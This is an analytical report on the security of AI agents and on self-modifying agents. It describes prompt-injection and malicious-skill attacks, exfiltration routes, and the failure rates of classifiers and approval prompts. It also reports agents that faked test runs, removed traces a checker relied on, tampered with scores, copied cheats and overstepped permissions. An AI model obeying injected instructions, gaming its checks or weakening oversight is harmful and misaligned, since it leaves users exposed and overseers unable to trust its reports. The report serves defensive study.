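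Attackers have begun to use the technique against office workers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a security company found fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers, with invisible instructions for any agent that reads the recipient's email. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Established companies use the technique too. According to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse, but has agreed to stop.

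### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, collecting the private data and sending it out. The theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing. If the agent with the receipts had no access to other private files, there would have been little to steal. If the user had written every file it read, none would have contained the hidden line. If it had no way to send anything, it could not have sent out the passport scans.

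The third ability is the hardest to spot, because an agent can leak data without an email account. Even a request for a web page or a picture can carry information to the server that receives it.

Coding products used to restrict this ability. When OpenAI gave its cloud version of Codex internet access in June 2025, it left the access off by default and warned of prompt injection and stolen code (Willison, *Codex agent internet access*). In January 2026, code running in ChatGPT's sandbox could still contact the internet only through approved sources of software packages and a tool for fetching certain public addresses (Willison, 2026, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*). An office agent is much less useful with such limits. To answer a customer's complaint, it has to read a stranger's email, look up the customer's orders and send a reply, which takes all three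 abilities.

Companies can limit an agent's outward communication to approved addresses, but data can still leak if one of those addresses can be used to send it elsewhere. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records that, within two days of Cowork's launch, researchers had found a way to get files out through an approved site.

Willison's argument covers only data theft. An agent that passes his test may still do damage, because an injected instruction to delete a folder or change a figure in a budget doesn't require access to private data or a way to send data out.

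### From a list of tools to a command line

A company can check a fixed list of tools one by one. If an assistant can look up an order, read a delivery address and issue a refund of up to $50, the company can work out the worst that each tool could do and set a daily limit on refunds. It also needs to check the tools together, because individually harmless tools can be dangerous in combination. Willison gives the example of a single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that let an agent read strangers' posts, read private projects and publish changes.

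A shell, the program that runs typed commands, would be a single entry on the list, but permission to use it covers nearly everything the computer can do, including running programs the agent hasn't written yet. Even a narrower permission may not restrict the agent much more. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of people using Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had told it to run any shell command without asking. Another 43% had given blanket approval to a language such as Python, which is practically the same because a Python program can run other commands.

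Nobody can check every possible command in advance, so developers usually limit what any command can affect. A sandbox does this, and it gives coding agents an advantage over agents that click on screens. A person or a program can search a coding agent's commands afterwards because they are text. Developers can also reverse the agent's edits with git, or delete the sandbox if it is damaged. A screen agent leaves a few hundred clicks and screenshots, and works directly in the user's programs. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* quotes Anthropic's warning that computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications."

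The advantage shrinks once the coding agent also handles email and accounts. A virtual machine protects the files outside it, but neither it nor git can take back a sent email or reverse a change to a customer record on another company's server. Pluto Security, a security company, examined Cowork and found that it browsed the web outside the virtual machine, in the user's own browser and with the user's logins. Cowork also kept detailed logs of commands, file operations and browser actions, even after the user had deleted a session, so an investigator could find out what the agent had done.

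Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Each new ability needs its own settings, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, and a general-purpose agent gains new abilities all the time.

### What outlasts the conversation

In a plain chat, a successful injection can spoil the answer and perhaps leak what is in the conversation. An agent that saves information can also carry the deception into later work. Suppose the hidden line in the receipt asks the agent to remember that a regular supplier has changed its bank details, and the agent saves this as a fact. When the user asks for a payment form a month later, the agent fills in the attacker's account number, although nothing it reads that day is malicious. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

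Saved code is worse than a saved note in one respect, because a model that rereads a false note has another chance to notice the error, whereas a script just runs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that some malicious skills set up scheduled jobs on the user's computer that kept contacting the attacker after the user had removed the skill. Clearing the agent's memory and skill folder would not stop such a job, because the operating system runs it.

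When a task runs on a schedule, especially in the cloud, no one is watching who might notice that the agent has been misled. ChatGPT Work can also start a task in response to an event. In one of OpenAI's examples, it updates a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. Anyone who can send feedback can therefore decide when the agent starts work and what it reads first.

### Skills as software from strangers

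An installed skill can use whatever access the agent already has, even if a stranger wrote it. In early 2026, anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Koi audited ClawHub and found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 5 February the count had reached at least 1,184 skills from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings. The malicious skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

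ClawHub was an extreme case. Elsewhere, estimates of the share of skills that are bad range from under 0.2% to 26%, mainly because researchers counted different things.

The highest figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which collected 31,132 skills in December 2025. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one, as *SkillProbe* (2026) reports. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so this figure is weak evidence of how many skill authors meant harm. The collection also left out 7,353 skills whose source had already disappeared, and malicious skills were probably overrepresented among them.

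In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested skills for malicious intent by running them. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries, neither of them ClawHub, and used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 that looked suspicious. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and watched whether it tried to send them anywhere. Of these, 762 did something that needed a closer look, and two researchers confirmed that 157 were malicious. That is 0.16% of the collection and less than 4% of the suspicious-looking skills, so a scanner that only reads the files will raise many false alarms. The 0.16% is probably too low, because the researchers never ran the rest of the collection. More than half of the confirmed cases came from one actor, and the registries removed all 157.

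The newest study, *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace in July and August 2026, leaving out the most popular skills and those that were unused. It rated about one in twenty as suspicious or malicious. The ratings are based on a model's scores, which human reviewers hadn't finished checking, so these cases are unconfirmed. The researchers read in full 140 of the skills rated harmless and found no missed threats.

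They also measured what a skill could do if a person or the agent misused it. Half of the skills showed signs that they could run shell commands, 31% that they could send data over the network, and 13% that they could use passwords or keys. Users can't easily learn this beforehand. A skill's author may list the tools it uses, but only about one in eight did, and 59% of those lists were incomplete. The agent may use the listed tools without asking, but it isn't restricted to them, so even a careful-looking list removes questions the user would otherwise get.

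ClawHub responded to the February campaign by checking every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans them all daily, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). The daily scan is meant to catch skills that were clean when people first installed them but changed later.

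Anthropic introduced its own skill scanning for Enterprise customers in August. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* explains that Claude reviews a third-party skill whenever somebody uploads or edits it, before it can run in the organisation. According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, the scan doesn't cover skills that an organisation had before it turned the feature on, or skills that developers upload through Anthropic's programming interface, and an organisation's owners can allow some skills that fail. Individual subscribers, who have no security department to check skills for them, don't get the scanning.

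### Damage without an attacker

Agents also do harm when everyone means well. Someone might ask an agent to tidy a receipts folder and remove duplicates. The agent finds two taxi receipts from the same day for the same amount and deletes one, but they were for the trips to and from the airport. The instruction was vague, and the agent's reading was reasonable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* that Anthropic added deletion protection to Cowork after a user accidentally lost files.

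Clear instructions help less than one might expect. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that its automatic checks stopped inside the company. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The third was a command that would have ended processes across about two thousand groups of programs, along with queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In at least the first two, Claude was pursuing a legitimate goal but took a riskier route or more power than the job needed. An office agent with email and file sharing has many more such routes.

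### Approving without reading

The traditional protection against all of this is to ask the user. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode lets it read files freely but requires it to ask before editing them or running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, which is to be expected because most are probably harmless. They refuse more often when they have something substantial to read, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

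Anthropic tested how closely people check approval requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what seemed to be an ordinary coding study. Partway through, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline usually called approval fatigue. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but they were paid professionals who knew that somebody was evaluating them.

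Cowork's users are less likely to be able to read the command. Anthropic's advice at launch included watching for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", which *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) calls unfair to ask of people who don't program. Users may also not realise how much access they have given. Syracuse University's guidance on Cowork warns that someone could point it at a folder containing student records, and nobody else at the university would be able to see what happened. An office worker can judge a request to share a named file with a named person, but not a request to run a 40-line script.

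### What the safeguards catch

Anthropic and OpenAI combine several safeguards, and each leaves something out.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Keeps the agent's programs away from files the user hasn't shared | Email, online accounts and the user's own browser |
| Deletion protection | Makes Cowork ask before it permanently deletes a file | Wrong changes to a file that still exists |
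| Approval by the user | Pauses the agent before important actions | Requests that people accept without reading |
| Review by a second model | Blocks actions that look harmful or don't fit the request | Actions the reviewer misjudges |
| Administrator limits | Restrict tools, network access and sensitive actions across an organisation | People with no administrator |

Anthropic says the chance of an attack on Cowork is "non-zero" even with safeguards, and warns that computer use bypasses the permission checks on Cowork's other tools. On its safety page, it strongly advises against using Cowork's browser tools for anything involving sensitive information. That advice is sound, but following it rules out much of the work people buy an office agent to do.

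The companies increasingly have a second model approve actions instead of the user. OpenAI calls this auto-review, and Anthropic calls it auto mode. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action, and if it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for most subscribers in August 2026, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps.

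Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

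Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate was 7%, counting attacks Anthropic had never seen. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier independent test, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported at the time, partly because auto mode wasn't checking file edits.

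Anthropic's strongest result is for prompt injection. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review, so the reviewing model stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Only 0.09% of attacks on Claude succeeded without the classifier, so most of the protection seems to have come from the models themselves.

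Attackers can repeat a cheap attack many times, however. If each attempt works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts works is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At a 0.09% success rate, an attacker who sent a thousand emails would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is a much better result, but the sample is too small to rule out rare failures. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, attacks could still succeed in as many as 4% of new scenarios. But the testers designed them to defeat an older Claude model rather than choosing them at random, and a real attacker could practise on the current one.

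Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation before trusting it against injection. A malicious software package could come with instructions that look just like normal installation steps, and it is hard to see how a reviewer would tell the difference. (Agents in auto mode also work nine times longer between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, so a person has fewer chances to notice what the reviewer missed.)

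Willison prefers safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, regardless of what injected text makes the model do. Such text can still make an answer wrong, but stealing data becomes much harder. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was "not meant for everyone", because it makes ChatGPT less useful, and recommended it for people at higher risk. People who don't use it rely mainly on the model to detect injected instructions.

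## Whether an agent keeps to its purpose after changing itself

Claude withstood 72 attack scenarios in auto mode, but the result applied to three models running in one version of a harness. An agent that saves skills or rewrites its harness soon differs from the tested version, even if no one attacks it.

Ren and colleagues write the agent examined in a safety test as $A_0 = (\theta_0, \Sigma_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma_0$ is the scaffold around them. After $n$ changes to the scaffold, the agent is $A_n = (\theta_0, \Sigma_n)$. The old test result may no longer hold, even though the weights are the same. Suppose the receipts agent passes a test in which it always asks before deleting a file. Three months later it has saved a skill for tidying folders, with a script that deletes duplicates. The model might still ask before deleting a file itself, but it runs the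 script without asking.

Tests of ability don't fill this gap. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an evaluation of capability can't show that a change is safe unless it also measures the behaviour that matters for safety. A benchmark for expense sheets might well score the tidying skill as an improvement.

Changes like this can go wrong in three ways. A change can raise the agent's score without improving its work. The agent can gradually behave less safely as it accumulates memories, tools and edits. A change can also weaken a safeguard on the agent.

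### Higher scores without better work

A system that keeps the edits with the best scores will also keep edits that exploit a weakness in the test. If the verifier for expense sheets only counts rows, an agent can pass by adding an invented row for every receipt it can't read.

*SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI that measured how often this happens. Agents repeatedly rewrote programs to improve them, guided by a measure of quality that took little compute, and the researchers then checked the results under more realistic conditions. On KernelBench, which asks for faster code for graphics chips, 73.8% of the optimisations improved that measure without improving real performance. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. These agents were rewriting other programs, not their own harness, but a self-modifying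 agent's edits have to pass the same kind of test.

Choosing agents by score doesn't always make them more likely to game their scoring. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often this happened in a series of agents whose harness a system had repeatedly rewritten, using 38 cases of a kind not used to choose the agents. The first agent gamed its scoring in 55% of cases, a later one in 39% and the latest in 32%. An agent designed by people did so in 39%.

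The system used one signal to guide agents during their work and a separate grade to decide which agents survived, so an agent had less to gain from inflating the signal. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites were responsible for the results, and the latest agent's lead over the human design was only about three cases out of 38. But the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that self-modification always leads to more cheating.

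### Edits that weaken a check

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case in 2025. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had not run. The researchers asked the system to remove this fault, and a checking program searched each agent's records for signs of it. One variant got a perfect score by removing the traces that the program relied on, despite instructions not to. The fault remained, but the program could no longer detect it. This could have happened without any planned deception, because the system counted the edit as a success when the score went up.

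In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched for such edits in the published records of five systems. They define harness tampering as an edit that breaks a rule of honest bookkeeping in how a system runs, scores, selects or records its agents, or in what it passes on to later agents. In one example, two lines in an ordinary-looking change replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

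A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, audited every round and flagged at least one case of tampering in 63.1% of rounds for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6% for Hyperagents, the system that can also edit its own meta agent. The flagged edits often survived in the line of agents that led to the best one.

An edit counts as tampering regardless of intent or whether it helped the agent. Even a careless log that leaves out some results counts, so these rates don't mean that the agents cheated in most rounds. In Hyperagents, the agents can't access the official evaluator, so many of the findings there probably concern records and notes that the agents kept for themselves. The highest rate, 84.6%, came from ADAS, in which a fixed meta agent designs other agents, so the problem doesn't depend on an agent editing itself.

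When it had to search through a whole change, the auditor also wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits that the researchers had planted. At that rate, a round with 15 harmless edits would have a 62% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The planted edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary ones should cause fewer false alarms. Tampering seems common enough to need checking, but nobody knows exactly how common it is.

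### Safe behaviour that wears away

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. They found it in models that had retrained themselves and in agents that had changed only their memory, tools or workflow.

In one experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent fixed ordinary software bugs for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before the bug fixing to 54.4% after, and the share of requests it fully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor fully carried out the remaining 25%.

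Another experiment used 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a history of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. In a medical case, reassurance had earned good ratings, so the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models responded unsafely 71.8% of the time with these histories and never without them. The researchers wrote the histories to mislead the models, so this isn't an estimate of how often agents fail in normal use.

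The decline can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. The agent would have passed a safety test at round 50, but by round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

For workflows, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a system that rearranges the steps an agent takes. Over 20 rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it produced a sensible design in which the model writes three answers, then combines them or chooses one. But that last step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request can also be the most harmful.

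The researchers then added a cautionary instruction. In the memory experiments, they told the model to treat memories as reference and decide for itself. For the workflow, they told it to consider safety when choosing an answer.

| What changed | What they measured | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
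| Saved coding strategies | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Histories of past cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instruction helped every time, but never brought the agent back to where it had started.

In the tool experiment, agents received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that somebody might have tampered with. Averaged over eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. The worst model, GPT-4o, did so 76% of the time, which is the figure given in the paper's introduction. In just over half of these failures, the saved tool was faulty. In the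 others, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new situation required. These rates don't show how often an agent writing fresh code would have made the same mistake, so they are weaker evidence that saving tools does harm.

All those models are now old. In the most thorough follow-up, *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents carry harm forward in the skills they save. The researchers erased everything else between tasks, so any later change in behaviour had to come from the skills.

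In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings file to an outside address, and to save this as a skill for the team's standard setup. Much later, in a new session, somebody asks only for the standard setup. This request would be safe without the saved skill, but the agent follows the skill and sends the file.

The experiment used 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. The first 18 tasks alternate between batches of malicious tasks and related harmless ones, and the last three are harmless tasks in a new session. Claude Code, Codex, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw each ran with five methods of learning skills, and Hermes also ran with its built-in method, for 21 combinations. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Learning made the agents more useful on the harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more harmful on the malicious ones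 in 17, so a developer who compared methods only by usefulness would miss the increase in harm.

Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, a far higher share than most users would give them. All four agents also ran on MiniMax-M2.7, so the results are better evidence about how agents learn skills than about the models that Anthropic or OpenAI supply. Still, they confirm the basic mechanism in newer products than those of 2025.

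### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can also change because of what other agents have done, without anyone editing its code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade tricks to pass the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

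When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

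Agents seem to treat the accepted label partly as permission to cheat. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But no honest solution could pass, and the record also shows agents a method that works, which may explain why so many copied rejected cheats.

Self-modifying systems keep a similar record, an archive of earlier versions and their scores. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, and all 84 did when it was presented as a teammate's. So a system that cheats successfully once, by luck, might learn from its own archive to cheat again.

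At least one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The gap narrowed to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

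Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and few real jobs have a test that honest work can't pass. But agents have also targeted their own scoring outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It seemed to METR that they did this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Whether an agent would protect its own goals

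An older theoretical argument predicts the opposite of drift. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a rational agent able to rewrite itself would try to keep its goals as they are. If $U$ measures how well the agent's present goals are met, it should make a rewrite only when

$$E[U \mid \text{rewrite}] > E[U \mid \text{no rewrite}].$$

An agent deciding whether to change itself judges both outcomes by its present goals, because those are the only ones it has when it decides. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and considers a change that would make it enjoy burning them. Its future self would be content, but there would be fewer books, so the agent rejects the change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also has to justify every rewrite by its present measure of utility. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals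 to make a threat credible.

The argument assumes that the agent has stable goals, can foresee how a rewrite would affect them, and decides for itself which rewrites to keep. The last assumption fails in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where fixed rules determine which agents are kept. The rules don't compare a new agent's aims with its parent's. Any safe behaviour that the tests don't measure can disappear without affecting the score.

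Small risks add up in such a system. Suppose each surviving edit has a 1% chance of breaking some safe behaviour that no test covers. After 80 edits in one line of descent, the chance that none has done so is $0.99^{80}$, about 45%. The 1% is invented, and real edits can also improve behaviour, as they apparently did in the line of research agents whose cheating fell.

Refusal rates fell sharply in SE-Agent and the AFlow workflow even though both ran on unchanged weights. A frozen model should add some stability, because its weights still contain whatever it learned in training about harmful requests, and the same model proposes the edits.

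An agent that preserved its goals would also preserve a wrong one, and might resist developers who tried to correct it. It would therefore need the right goal before it gained the ability to rewrite itself. Today's systems mostly keep whatever scores well, so the more immediate task is to notice when their behaviour has changed.

### Testing and reviewing each change

The obvious remedy is to test the agent again after each change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) turns this into a formal rule. An agent $A_k$ should adopt a change $c$ only if there is enough evidence that

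$$J(A_k \oplus c) > J(A_k),$$

where $A_k \oplus c$ is the agent with the change and $J$ is the average reward it can expect on users' tasks. Otherwise, it keeps the old version. But the rule protects only what the reward measures. The tidying skill would pass if users' tasks reward a tidy folder and say nothing about asking first.

Robeyns and colleagues, who built SICA, suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, which each version must pass before it edits the next one. Two studies show what these tests could look like. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents gather experience on harmless household tasks, then gives them a separate set of harmful instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares how often models give unsafe answers with and without an accumulated memory.

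Retesting takes a lot of work if the harm is rare. After $n$ tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that an agent misbehaves in less than 1% of cases, a developer therefore needs about 300 tests without a failure. Doing this for every version in a run that produces 80 would take about 24,000 tests. If the system also uses those tests to choose agents, it will start to favour agents that merely pass them, so the developer has to keep some tests out of the selection. A personal assistant may save a memory after any conversation, which is too often for a full retest. Testing at intervals takes less work, but an agent can become unsafe between tests, and the refund agent went from safe to unsafe in about ten rounds.

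A second approach is to have a separate reviewer check each change. Wang and colleagues tested how well language models can review changes by planting tampering in real harness edits, alongside harmless edits with the same apparent purpose. When told which lines to judge, Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time and GPT 5.6 Luna 89.6%, at about a thirtieth of the cost. When the models had to find the suspicious lines themselves, Luna caught 74.9% of the tampering and the best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, caught 86.7%.

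Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, a reviewer for an agent's skills. When the agent saves a skill, one model looks for unsafe steps and another deletes or narrows them, without adding anything. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk. It also retires skills that keep leading to harm.

In tests with OpenClaw, SafeEvolve reduced the share of new-session tasks in which the agent retrieved an unsafe skill from 35.3% to 8.7%, and the share that ended in harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also removed some steps that later tasks needed. A second version tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it. This version kept usefulness within 1.3 points of an agent without the protection while reducing harm by 16 points.

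Vaid's results suggest that a reviewer should also hide rejected work from other agents, though Vaid leaves testing this to future experiments. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but mainly when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

### Undoing changes and reading the record

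If a bad change gets through anyway, a developer can go back to an earlier version. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the scaffold are usually easier to reverse than changes to the weights. They also trace the idea to Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s on the success-story algorithm, which lets a program undo its own modifications. In its simplest form, the program keeps a change made at time $v$ only if

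$$\frac{R(t) - R(v)}{t - v} > \frac{R(t)}{t},$$

where $R(t)$ is all the reward it has received up to the present time $t$. Say an agent has earned 100 points in 100 hours and made a change halfway through. If it earned 60 of those points after the change, the change stays. If it earned only 40, the agent undoes it. With several changes, each has to be followed by a faster rate of reward than the one before it.

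An automatic rule like this undoes changes that reduce reward. It would have kept the refund agent's new habit, because the high ratings caused the problem. Someone reviewing safety has to decide separately which version was the last good one, and a fault may be much older than the first sign of trouble. Restoring old code also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. For agents that update their models, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes keeping the records needed for a rollback as a practice that is not yet routine.

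A good record makes it easier to find the right version. *Self-Harness* (2026) recommends recording every edit with the behaviour it should change, the part of the harness it modifies, the evidence that prompted it and the test result that justified keeping it. Zhang and colleagues, who built Hyperagents, log every prompt, tool call, code change and result, and have published the logs so that outside researchers could audit the system later. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also made it possible to trace how one variant had defeated its check.

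An agent that can edit its own logging can damage its records, as that variant did. Somebody also has to read the records, and Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems may come to change faster than people can audit them.

Robeyns and colleagues rely heavily on people being able to see what SICA does. A web page shows each step, and the second model watches for trouble. They argue that frozen weights make it difficult, though not impossible, for a model to hide messages in its written reasoning. They consider such visibility "clearly inadequate" on its own for systems that also change their weights.

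### What an agent may edit

All these remedies work better if the agent can't change them. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb, depended on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules, according to Ren and colleagues. Modern systems give much of that job to software, which an agent may be able to edit.

The SICA agent could edit all of its own code, including its oversight mechanisms. One of these is the second model, which Robeyns and colleagues count among their safety measures. SICA also rewards agents for costing less to run, and running the second model costs money. An edit that made the second model check less often could therefore raise the agent's score, even if the agent had no intention of escaping oversight.

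Zhang and colleagues set a different limit, preventing the agent from changing the evaluator and a few other parts of Hyperagents. The agent's code runs in containers with no general internet access. *Self-Harness* is stricter, allowing only limited edits to parts of the harness that the developers listed in advance.

Locking the evaluator prevents an agent from changing its score directly, but not from exploiting a badly designed test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend varied tests, regular replacements and human oversight. They also point out that a system will optimize for a measure even if it is biased. For example, an agent that learns to predict which papers a conference accepts will also learn the reviewers' prejudices.

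A more basic objection to fixed parts is that they may limit how far an agent can improve. Zhang and colleagues say their restrictions help with safety and stability but prevent full self-modification. Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the evaluator never changed. They would like later systems to edit more of themselves, eventually including the evaluation and the hardware, but note that every real system has some fixed boundary.

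A small first step was to let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The table gives the average score across two tasks, judging papers and writing robot rewards. The starting agent averaged 0.030.

| Rule for choosing parents | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice throughout | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then editable by the agents | 0.491 |
| Fixed rule written by people | 0.532 |

The differences aren't statistically significant, and they don't suggest that keeping the rule fixed limited the system. The agents soon came up with well-known methods for balancing promising parents against untried ones, then added complications that didn't reliably help.

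It is also much safer to let an agent change the rule for choosing parents than to let it change the evaluator. If the agent chooses parents badly, later agents will score lower and people can see that, whereas a bad change to the evaluator can raise their scores.
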